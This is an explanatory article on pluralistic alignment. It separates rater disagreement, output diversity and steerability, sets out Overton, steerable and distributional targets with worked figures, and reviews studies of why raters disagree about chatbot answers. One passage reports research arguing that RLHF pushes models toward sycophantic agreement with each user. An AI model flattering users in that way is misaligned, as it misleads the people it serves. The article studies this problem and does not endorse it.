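# Rater Disagreement, Output Diversity and Steerability in Pluralistic Alignment

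## Three things called "diverse preferences"

Pluralistic alignment is the study of how a language model should respond when the people it serves disagree. Researchers in the field often use the phrase "diverse preferences" for three different things: disagreement among the people who judge a model's answers, variety among the answers a model gives to one prompt, and a model's ability to adopt a viewpoint on request. These are easy to confuse because each produces what looks like a mix of opinions.

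*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a hypothetical example about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In it, 50% of the population choose to expand them broadly (A), 30% to expand them with exemptions (B), and 20% to keep current access (C). These shares are the *opinion distribution* on the question, and the people who hold these opinions, here the city's residents, are the *reference population*.

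*Rater disagreement* means that different people judge the same answer, or the same pair of answers, differently. For example, two residents comparing an answer that argues for A with one that argues for C may well prefer different answers.

If we put the question to a model instead of the residents, in ten fresh conversations, seven replies might favour A, two B and one C. The model's *output diversity* is how much its answers to one fixed prompt differ from each other. We can measure it without knowing anything about the city.

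When the prompt also tells the model to speak for people with limited mobility, the model, which had mostly favoured A, argues for B on the ground that some residents cannot reach a clinic unless a car takes them to the door. *Steerability* is how far the answers change when the prompt supplies a viewpoint, a group, a value or a set of examples to follow. (In Wu and Bodhwani's version, the prompt tells the model to put access for such people first, which is a value rather than a group.) But the model may have chosen B because of a cliché about disabled people, while the residents with limited mobility split in some quite different way. Wu and Bodhwani therefore distinguish a change in the answers from *fidelity*, which is how well a steered answer agrees with independent evidence about the viewpoint or group.

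All of this variety can be observed, but what a pluralistic model should achieve is a separate question. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for the field, proposes three goals, which Wu and Bodhwani's survey keeps. A model can present all the reasonable answers (Overton pluralism), faithfully reflect a perspective that someone specifies (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as a stated population gives it (distributional pluralism).

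### The phrase in use

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) use "diverse preferences" in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* to mean disagreement between people. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements that would win as much approval as possible from a group with conflicting opinions on moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. Participants preferred its statements to those of models that were only prompted more than 70% of the time. The diversity is all in the people's opinions, so a good result on the question of car-free streets would be one statement, perhaps something close to B, and the model would have no reason to vary it.

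In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to make a model's answers more varied. When they repeatedly prompted Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random persona, the model's output used the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. Their method trains a model to produce good answers that are rare among its own samples. They score diversity on this task by dividing the number of distinct names, cities or occupations by the number of valid answers. The calculation doesn't use a survey of real names or any measure of disagreement between people.

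*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "diverse preferences" to mean preferences that differ between users, and tests whether a model can pick the answer that suits a given user. It combines value profiles from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, with style preferences, such as warm or cold and verbose or concise, to create 288 user profiles. The best models chose correctly less than 75% of the time when the prompt contained a user's full profile. They chose correctly more than 99% of the time when it contained only the relevant preferences. These results concern steerability, and would hold even if each model gave the same verdict on every repetition.

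Some papers use the phrase "diverse preferences" for the whole field. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines pluralistic alignment as serving diverse preferences simultaneously. Others use one part of the field to stand for the whole. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), for example, equates pluralistic alignment with steerability for the purposes of its experiments. This is fine when the paper says so, but it becomes a problem when a result about one kind of diversity is presented as a result about pluralistic alignment in general.

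A developer might, for example, hire raters who disagree, average their scores, and then advertise a model that reflects many views. But a mean cannot show whether the raters agreed or split. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that HelpSteer2, a public dataset of ratings, at first contained only the mean of five raters' scores. A later release added the individual ratings. Another developer might raise output diversity until every batch of answers to the street question includes A, B and C, and claim that the model now represents the city. Neither developer has compared the model's answers with what the residents think.

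### A model as a distribution over answers

To make such a comparison one has to know what a model's "answer" is. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the software picks one, appends it, and repeats the step until the answer ends. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$:

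$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

So the model assigns a probability to every possible reply to the street question rather than having a single answer. When the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities (*sampling*), the reply a user sees is one draw. Many possible replies argue for A in different words, and the probability of A as a position is the sum of their probabilities.

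Nobody can compute that sum directly. Researchers can make the model reply with a single letter and read off the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C", or they can draw many replies, sort them by position and count them. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating the two methods as interchangeable. The counts also vary by chance. If a model's probabilities were exactly 50%, 30% and 20%, only about one in twelve batches of ten replies would contain exactly five As, three Bs and two Cs.

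The *sampling temperature* $T$ adjusts the draw. The network gives each candidate token a raw score, or logit, and a standard formula turns these logits into probabilities. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) defines the temperature as a positive number that divides the logits before this conversion. At $T = 1$, the probabilities stay as training left them. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) explains that lower temperatures favour the likely tokens further, while higher ones push the distribution toward equal probabilities.

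On the street question the effect is easy to compute if the model must reply with one letter. Dividing the logits by $T$ amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. Start from 50%, 30% and 20%:

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |

A stays more probable than B, and B more probable than C, at every temperature. If the software takes the most probable token each time (greedy decoding, the limit as $T$ approaches zero), the model always answers A. The effect of temperature is harder to predict for longer answers, because temperature acts on each token given the tokens before it, not on the position the whole text takes.

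### How training moves the probabilities

Pre-training, a model's first training stage, raises the probability it assigns to each next token in a huge body of text. The resulting model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) had Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model fresh from pre-training, continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

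This further training is called *post-training*. It commonly begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to give those answers a high probability. They still use next-token prediction, but with far less data, and they measure the model's error only on the tokens of the answer. If the example answers to political questions all weigh both sides, the model will tend to weigh both sides of the street question too.

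In preference training, which comes next, a person sees one prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a single score. The language model then generates answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022. According to Lambert, it used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on about 31,000 others. Current pipelines have many more rounds and add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics.

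The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model trained solely to maximize its score will learn to produce answers that score higher than they deserve. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. A heavier penalty keeps the model closer to the starting model but limits how much training can raise the score. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

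In this standard recipe, the reward model gives an answer one score, regardless of who is asking or who did the rating. Sorensen and colleagues object that the recipe fits an "average" preference and treats variation between people as noise. Lanchantin and colleagues add that all kinds of post-training tend to sharpen the distribution over answers. The first complaint is about what happens to the raters' disagreement, while the second is about the spread of the output, which has to be quantified.

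### Entropy and total variation distance

The usual number is *entropy*. For a distribution $P$ over answers,

$$H(P) = -\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log_2 P(y),$$

in units of bits. An answer with probability zero contributes nothing. For the residents' shares the sum is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1.737 + 0.2 \times 2.322 \approx 1.49 \text{ bits}.$$

Entropy is zero when every answer is the same, and with three answers its maximum is 1.58 bits, when the shares are equal. The residents, at 1.49 bits, are therefore close to as divided as three options allow. The model that favoured A in seven replies out of ten, B in two and C in one has an entropy of 1.16 bits if those proportions hold over many more replies. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer has which share, so the residents' figure would still be 1.49 bits if C had the 50% and A the 20%.

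*Total variation distance* compares two distributions, answer by answer:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \lvert P(y) - Q(y) \rvert$$

It runs from 0, when the two are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. Between the model's 70%, 20% and 10% and the residents' 50%, 30% and 20%, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2.$$

The sum is halved because any share that moves from one answer to another is counted twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. The result means that, to reproduce the residents' opinions, a fifth of the model's replies would have to switch from A, half of those to B and half to C.

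The entropy of a model's answers can be computed from those answers alone, but total variation distance requires a second distribution, so anyone reporting it has to say whose distribution that is. The same model's distance could differ depending on whether the comparison is with the city's residents, people who drive in from the suburbs, or people with limited mobility.

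## Exact definitions, and why none implies another

Rater disagreement, output diversity and steerability are each a spread, and they differ in what varies and what stays fixed. For rater disagreement, the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ stay fixed while the person varies. Sorensen and colleagues treat each member of a "jury" as a function $j_i(x, y)$, which gives a number for how much person $i$ values the answer. Raters disagree about an answer when these numbers differ. If raters compare two answers and a share $p$ prefer the first, two raters picked at random will choose differently with probability $2p(1-p)$.

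The opinion distribution doesn't determine this figure, even for the same people. Suppose one reply argues for A and another for C, and residents who hold A or C prefer the reply on their own side. The 30% who hold B could prefer either one. If they all prefer the reply for A, the vote is 80% to 20%, and two random residents disagree 32% of the time. If they all prefer the reply for C, the vote is split evenly and the figure is 50%.

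Output diversity concerns the single distribution $P(y \mid x)$, since only the random draw changes. For steerability, the question $x$ stays fixed while the prompt adds a condition $a$, so the model has a separate distribution $P(y \mid x, a)$ for each condition. The total variation distance between $P(y \mid x, a)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ measures how much the condition changes the distribution of answers.

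### The three targets

Sorensen and colleagues start from two kinds of answer. A *correct* answer is one that people can conclusively verify, or that the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with. A *reasonable* answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or the agreement of "significant swaths" of the population. Developers may add restrictions of their own, for safety for instance. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all pairs of a prompt and a reasonable answer to it, the *Overton window* of a prompt is

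$$W(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in \mathcal{R} \,\}.$$

The name comes from political science, where the Overton window is the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model $M$ is Overton-pluralistic if $M(x) = W(x)$. One long reply can satisfy this if it includes everything in the window. Because the definition is an equality, a model fails it by adding an unreasonable answer or leaving out a reasonable one.

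Someone has to choose what level of support counts as "significant swaths." With a threshold of 15%, all three positions on the street question are in the window. With a threshold of 25%, C is excluded, and a model that still lists it is including a position outside the window.

Steerable pluralism is defined relative to a declared set of attributes, which may be cultures, schools of thought or particular values. A model is steerably pluralistic if, for every prompt $x$ and every attribute $a$ in the set, its reply $M(x, a)$ faithfully reflects $a$, meaning that the reply is consistent with $a$ or follows from it. So a model can be steerably pluralistic for political parties but not for religions. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes the same target as a family of policies $\pi(y \mid x, w)$, where $w$ is a list of weights on goals such as safety and helpfulness. In that version,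 the model is conditioned on the weights, so a user can raise one slightly without naming any perspective.

Distributional pluralism is relative to a population $G$. For a given prompt, the model must be as likely to give each answer as the population is:

$$P(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

In practice researchers can only ask for a small total variation distance, since they estimate the right-hand side from a survey.

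Mathematically, the targets are a set, a function of a condition, and a distribution. Setting a threshold on the residents' shares gives a window, but the window doesn't determine the shares, because {A, B, C} fits both a city split 50/30/20 and one split 60/20/20.

### Four toy models

Four hypothetical models show that a model can meet one target without meeting another. For all four, the window is {A, B, C}, the population is the city's residents, and the attributes are the three positions.

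*List* answers every version of the question with the same text, which sets out A, B and C, so it covers the window. But it gives this text even when the prompt tells it to speak for someone who holds C, and it never gives a one-position answer, as the residents do. If we count the list as a separate answer, *List*'s total variation distance from the residents is 1. If we instead count each reply as one third A, one third B and one third C, the distance is 0.17.

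*Lottery* argues for A in 50% of its replies, B in 30% and C in 20%, whatever viewpoint the prompt names. Its distance from the residents is zero.

*Advocate* argues faithfully for any viewpoint the prompt states. If the prompt states none, it argues for A, and its distance from the residents is 0.5.

*Novelty* picks with equal probability among ten fluent positions that nobody in the city holds, such as opening the streets to cars only on dates that are prime numbers. When the prompt states a viewpoint, it switches to ten other positions that nobody holds.

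| Model | Overton | Steerable | Distributional | Entropy with no viewpoint stated | Change when the prompt asks for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | yes | no | no | 0 bits | 0 |
| Lottery | no | no | yes | 1.49 bits | 0 |
| Advocate | no | yes | no | 0 bits | 1 |
| Novelty | no | no | no | 3.32 bits | 1 |

List, Lottery and Advocate each meet a different target and fail the other two, so no target implies another. The last column gives the total variation distance between the answers with and without the instruction.

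Two of the "no" entries are open to dispute. Lottery fails the Overton target if each reply is judged alone, but Sorensen and colleagues also apply the term to a set of responses, and they suggest drawing several samples to approximate the window. Three replies from Lottery include all three positions 18% of the time, and ten replies do so 86% of the time. The entry would therefore become "yes" for a developer who merges a large batch of replies into one answer. A user who asks the original model once would still read a case for a single position.

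Advocate can argue for A, B or C on request, but turning it into List or Lottery requires information from outside the steered model. Somebody has to know which viewpoints are reasonable to produce List, and how common each one is to produce Lottery. Two recent methods extend steering in this way, and both need such outside information. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) presents a method that predicts how people with given values would judge an item, and notes that conditioning it on the value perspectives most frequent in its training data would yield a spectrum of answers. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) first prompts a model to act as many different agents, then combines a selection of them to represent a survey population.

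### Why variety and targets do not pair off

The table shows that the three kinds of variety can't be matched up with the three targets. Novelty has the highest output diversity of the four and changes as much as possible under instruction, yet it meets none of the targets. List meets the Overton target with no output diversity.

Steerability and steerable pluralism come closest to an implication. A model whose answers never change cannot faithfully reflect viewpoints that call for different answers, so steerable pluralism requires some steerability. Steerability isn't sufficient, because the answers must also faithfully reflect the viewpoint the model is steered toward.

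Output diversity is less closely tied to distributional pluralism. When a population is split and each reply takes one position, a model must vary its answers to match the population. But if everyone chose A, a model that always answered A would match them perfectly. It would also be Overton-pluralistic, because A would be the only answer in the window. Wu and Bodhwani note more generally that a concentrated distribution can be appropriate where people strongly agree.

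Rater disagreement doesn't appear in the table because it is a property of the residents, who are the same in all four rows. It is relevant to every target because people's judgements help to decide which answers are reasonable, whether a steered answer reflects a group, and how common each opinion is. But ratings are an imperfect source for any of these. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a rating depends on which candidate answers people are shown, and that respondents can't select a viewpoint that isn't among them.

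### Whose preferences?

So far the reference population has been the whole city. Wu and Bodhwani separate the choice of population from the choice of target, and sort the options for population into three classes. An *aggregate population* is any defined population that researchers evaluate without dividing it. A study falls under *country and region* when it conditions on geography or compares places, and under *subgroup* when it evaluates a part of the population defined by social or demographic attributes. A survey of one country can therefore supply an aggregate target, or a subgroup target if researchers break the answers down by age.

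The choice can reverse a verdict. Suppose that a fifth of the city's residents have limited mobility, and that they choose A, B and C in shares of 10%, 70% and 20%. The other residents must then split 60%, 20% and 20%, because the groups have to average out to the city's figures. For A, the sum is

$$0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.5.$$

Lottery still matches the city exactly, but its distance from the residents with limited mobility is 0.4. At a threshold of 15% support, A is no longer a reasonable answer within this group, so List goes outside the group's window by including A.

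Conditioning on groups doesn't remove the difficulty. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case in which two groups of equal size prefer an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that assigns each group the other's probability matches the overall population perfectly but is at distance 0.6 from each group.

They cross the three targets with the three classes of population and place published work in the resulting grid. From a corpus of 70 papers on pluralistic alignment and neighbouring subjects, 29 qualified, and these produced 38 assignments because a paper can count in more than one cell:

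| Target | Aggregate population | Country and region | Subgroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |

To qualify, a paper had to specify both a target and a population grounded in human evidence. Of the 41 papers left out, 16 defined an objective or a perspective but named no human reference, the most common reason for exclusion. That is a lot for a field that studies what different people want, although some of those papers are conceptual and had no reason to name one.

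Wu and Bodhwani caution that their grid covers only the papers their search found, so an empty cell means only that they found no eligible work. They also coded the papers just once, without an independent second coder. They add that the empty cell for steerable pluralism in an aggregate population depends heavily on their coding rules, because steering towards a general perspective often doesn't specify any population. The low count for Overton pluralism is more stable. When they keep only peer-reviewed papers, it falls to 2 of 24 assignments, compared with 10 for steerable pluralism and 12 for distributional pluralism.

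Wu and Bodhwani mark one paper as borderline. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) has "distributional pluralism" in its subtitle, but they file it under Overton pluralism because it measures how much of the range of human responses a model covers and whether the model's outputs stay inside that range. Their reading seems right under the definitions above. A model that answered A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each would cover the residents' whole range over enough samples, but its distance from their distribution would be 0.4.

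### Can one model meet all the targets?

The toy models show that a model can meet one target and miss another, but they don't show whether one model could meet them all. Sorensen and colleagues grant that meeting them all may be impossible, and that Overton pluralism in particular may conflict with distributional pluralism. In the street question, a model meets the Overton target in single replies only if every reply covers A, B and C. It meets the distributional target only if it gives each reply as often as the residents do, and most residents just name the position they hold. A model can therefore meet both only if the residents would themselves answer with the full list, or if there is just one reasonable answer and everybody gives it.

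A second conflict concerns opinions outside the Overton window. If 5% of residents wanted to bar an ethnic group from the streets, a distributional model would have to argue for that in one of every twenty replies. Sorensen and colleagues see this as a limitation of the target and suggest restricting it to reasonable answers. Dropping the 5% and rescaling the rest introduces a small, deliberate error, which puts the model at distance 0.05 from the actual population.

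A reply could also list the three positions with their shares. Sorensen and colleagues suggest something like this, showing the support for each answer, as a remedy for false balance. A reader who wants to know what people in the city think would find it more useful than anything Lottery produces. But it doesn't strictly meet the distributional target, because the model describes the distribution without giving its own answers in those proportions.

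The conflict is much less serious for a whole system than for a single reply. A system could list the positions by default, argue for a viewpoint when a user states one, and sample answers in the residents' proportions when a researcher asks it to simulate a survey. Its developers still couldn't claim that it meets all three targets for the same prompt. Wu and Bodhwani cite Modular Pluralism, in which several language models collaborate, as a system that pursues more than one target.

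### Fitting a single user

A further aim, *personalization*, is to give each user answers that suit them. Researchers disagree on how it relates to the three targets. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* classifies it as steerable pluralism conditioned on the user's values, and Sorensen and colleagues call customization an important application of that target. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) treats personalized and pluralistic alignment together as one kind of personalization. Wu and Bodhwani separate the two, arguing that predicting one person's preferences doesn't show that a system represents disagreement in a population.

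The definition allows the condition $a$ to be "the opinions of this user". But a reply can suit users without reflecting their opinions. For example, a resident who holds C may want the best case for A before a public meeting.

The numbers also favour keeping the aims apart. A model that always answers A gives a randomly chosen resident their own opinion half the time. Lottery does so with probability

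$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38.$$

So the model that matches the city's distribution of opinions exactly does worse for individual residents than one at distance 0.5 from that distribution. A perfectly personalized model would answer each resident with that resident's own opinion. If all residents asked equally often, its pooled answers would split 50/30/20, but no resident would read an argument for a position they didn't already hold.

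The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that give each user their own reward function. There isn't enough data to train a separate model for each person, so these methods treat each user as a mixture of a few shared components and estimate the mixture from a handful of choices. The survey warns that these methods can narrow what users read and reinforce what they already think.

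Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), argue that RLHF can have a similar effect even when nobody has asked for personalization, because it encourages models to agree with each user. They report evidence from two frontier models under prompts designed to pressure them, and conclude that pluralistic alignment cannot succeed for a population if it fails in the individual conversation. This is true of Overton pluralism, at least where each user reads a single reply, but not of distributional pluralism, since Lottery gives every user a one-sided reply and still matches the city.

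## Disagreement among raters

When two people compare the same pair of answers and choose differently, the dataset contains one vote for each answer, whatever the reason. One of them may have misread the instructions, or been tired and clicked the wrong button. The prompt may have been ambiguous. One may like short answers while the other wants detail under headings. They may also disagree about when a model should refuse a request, or hold different values, for example about car-free streets.

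*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) sorts disagreements about whether an output is safe by what would resolve them. *Operational failures* are slips and misunderstandings, such as when raters who should judge only the model's reply also judge the user's message. Better training and quality control would reduce these. *Policy ambiguity* arises when the wording of a rule leaves room for interpretation. Under a ban on "offensive language", for instance, it's unclear how to rate a text that quotes such language to teach about it. The developer can fix this by rewriting the rule. *Value pluralism* means raters hold different views of what is harmful. Rewriting the rule won't remove these differences, so somebody has to decide how to accommodate them.

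Oesterling and colleagues admit that ambiguity and pluralism are hard to tell apart, because clarifying a rule often means taking a side. If the rule is that outputs should encourage freedom and equality, any more precise version will favour some people's understanding of those words over others'.

Better instructions can also hide a disagreement without settling it. If the guidelines tell raters to prefer the shorter of two correct answers, the votes will converge, but some raters will still like more detail. Under a rule like this, or one about refusals, the votes measure how well raters follow the rule, and the developer can no longer use them to find out what people want.

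### Rating the same pair twice

Repeated ratings separate change within a person from difference between people. Suppose that person $i$ prefers the first answer with probability $q_i$ each time they see a pair, and that $q_i$ averages $p$ over all raters. As before, two people picked at random disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, while one person who rates the pair twice contradicts themselves with probability $2q_i(1-q_i)$. The difference between these rates, averaged over people, is

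$$2p(1-p) - 2\,\mathbb{E}[q_i(1-q_i)] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q_i),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(q_i)$ is the variance between people. It is zero when everyone leans the same way to the same degree. Three hypothetical pools of raters show the range:

| Pool | One person contradicts themselves | Two people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Half pick the first answer 80% of the time, half pick it 20% of the time | 32% | 50% |
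| Half always pick the first answer, half always pick the second | 0% | 50% |

In an ordinary dataset, where each person rates a pair once, all three pools would produce an even split. If each person rated the same pair several times, the people who pick at random would give inconsistent answers, showing that they have no preference to represent. Repeated ratings from people who always choose the same response would only confirm that they disagree with each other.

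The few repeated ratings of chatbot answers suggest that a good deal of disagreement comes from individual raters changing their minds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. Slight preferences were less stable than strong ones, so the researchers tested models only on pairs where the rater had called one answer "much better". Ten people are too few to give a general rate, and some of the changes may have been only to "about the same".

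*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) has more data but a weaker test, since it compares each rater's scores on similar prompts instead of identical ones. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings from people in 75 countries, the median rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. In another dataset, PluriHarms, the median rater's scores differed this much on about a third of pairs. Some of these changes may be reasonable responses to differences between the prompts.

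But stable differences between raters don't always reflect different values. A rater who has misread the instructions will probably misread them the same way three days later. Asking raters for their reasons is of limited help, because people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which raters didn't notice that the researchers had swapped their preferences.

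### Why people disagree about chatbot answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on the causes of disagreement. It uses the individual ratings behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four raters compared each pair, chose an answer or a tie, and marked any preference as significant or slight. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between a rater's scores for the two answers as a slight preference, and a larger difference as a significant one.

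A pair counted as *diverging* if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless all the ratings were ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The public version of HelpSteer2 had only about 10,000 pairs because its creators had removed those with high disagreement.

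To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of them then independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
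|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of capability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

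Answer length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In MultiPref, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Underspecified prompts also cause disagreement. One prompt told a chatbot, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). In one answer, the chatbot described itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it displayed a command line and waited.

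Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. The shares support this, although the row for errors is ambiguous. It concerns errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed by mistake and others may have noticed but judged forgivable.

Little in the table resembles the dispute about car-free streets. Views on refusal come closest to moral values, and they matter much more in MultiPref than in HelpSteer2, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's Harmless dataset. What raters disagree about therefore depends a great deal on which prompts the developers chose.

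### Reward models and model judges on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on these ratings and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Ideally, a model would give the two answers similar scores when raters were divided. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, scored the answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when most called a tie. The gap was 1.22 points on diverging pairs and 1.34 on the most sharply divided ones, which is closer to the gap for agreed winners than to the gap for ties.

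Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the gap between scores could identify the sharply divided pairs. Random guessing would rank a divided pair as more divisive than an agreed one 50% of the time. The standard reward models did so between 40% and 49% of the time, even when the training data included every individual rating. They then trained a model to predict a mean and a variance for each answer. It chose the preferred answer as accurately as the standard models, and ranked the divided pair as more divisive 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted the full distribution of HelpSteer2 scores reached 64.8%. These models detect some disagreement, but a developer who relied on them would miss many divided pairs.

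Developers also use language models as judges, in place of people, to compare other models' answers. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested chose a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which raters agreed and 73.8% of those on which they diverged. On HelpSteer2, it chose a winner somewhat less often when raters diverged (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%). It also consistently favoured certain kinds of answer. When one answer complied with a request, the other refused, and human raters were divided, the judge favoured the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For underspecified prompts, it gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked the user for clarification.

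Rater disagreement matters for benchmarks because a model can lose points for a policy that many people support. Zhang and colleagues used one of their new reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on a model judge. In 21 of them, the disagreement was between complying and refusing, and the judge preferred the compliant answer every time. They recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability.

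### Several acceptable answers

A forced choice between two answers can't show that a rater finds both acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. The 107 prompts came from topics in Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and work, and three participants judged the answers to each prompt. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two participants accepted the same answer, and this was true of more than one answer. Training that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the other accepted answers.

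Chua and colleagues give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Some people would answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and others 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A rater who thinks about the history might well accept both.

The participants were lenient, accepting 625 of the 963 answers they judged (65%). If each acceptance were an independent random event with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have two or more answers with majority support, so the observed 79% isn't evidence that acceptance followed cultural lines. That evidence comes from the participants' written reasons, which Chua and colleagues illustrate with a few examples. In one, about solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted practical advice, and two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against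 career obligations.

Raters can also agree about a prompt that has several acceptable answers. Three raters who all accept the same two answers agree completely, and might all prefer the same one if they had to choose. The study does show that comparing two answers doesn't reveal whether the losing answer was good enough.

### Can language models predict disagreement?

If a model could predict when people will disagree, developers could find pairs that divide raters without paying several raters for each one. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models of 8 to 671 billion parameters predict the share of raters who would choose each label. The five datasets covered hate speech, emotions and HelpSteer2's chatbot preferences.

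The models were worst at predicting disagreement about chatbot preferences (HelpSteer2) and posts whose emotion was ambiguous. The best correlation between a model's predicted variance and the actual variance among raters was 0.46 for hate speech but only 0.23 for HelpSteer2. Small models that Ni and colleagues trained on human labels reached up to 0.55 on hate speech, but at most 0.02 on HelpSteer2.

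Ni and colleagues also tested the models on the most divided items, where between a third and a half of raters had chosen the minority label. On HelpSteer2, one of the small models was off by 0.094 on average, and the best large model by 0.180. A program that always guessed an even split would be off by at most 0.167 on these items. The large model therefore did worse than a constant guess, and the small model's result doesn't show that it could identify what divided raters.

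Models trained to reason on tasks with checkable answers, such as DeepSeek-R1, did worse than their ordinary counterparts in most comparisons on the items that divided raters most. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that those from reasoning models usually relied on the assumption that all raters would apply the guidelines the same way. Ordinary models improved when prompted to think step by step, so reasoning itself may not be the problem. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

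Ni and colleagues also got better predictions of disagreement when they asked the models directly for the share of raters choosing each label than when they sampled ten answers and counted them. For the sampled answers, they asked for the most likely human label, so a model that was sure of the majority's choice would give the same label ten times, even if it could have estimated the size of the minority.

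The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition added the harder task of predicting what each rater would choose. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's four datasets, which cover sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. In one item, Steve says "hi" and the reply is "hi". Four raters scored the reply's sarcasm as 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 6. One task was to predict the distribution of such scores, and the other was to predict each rater's score.

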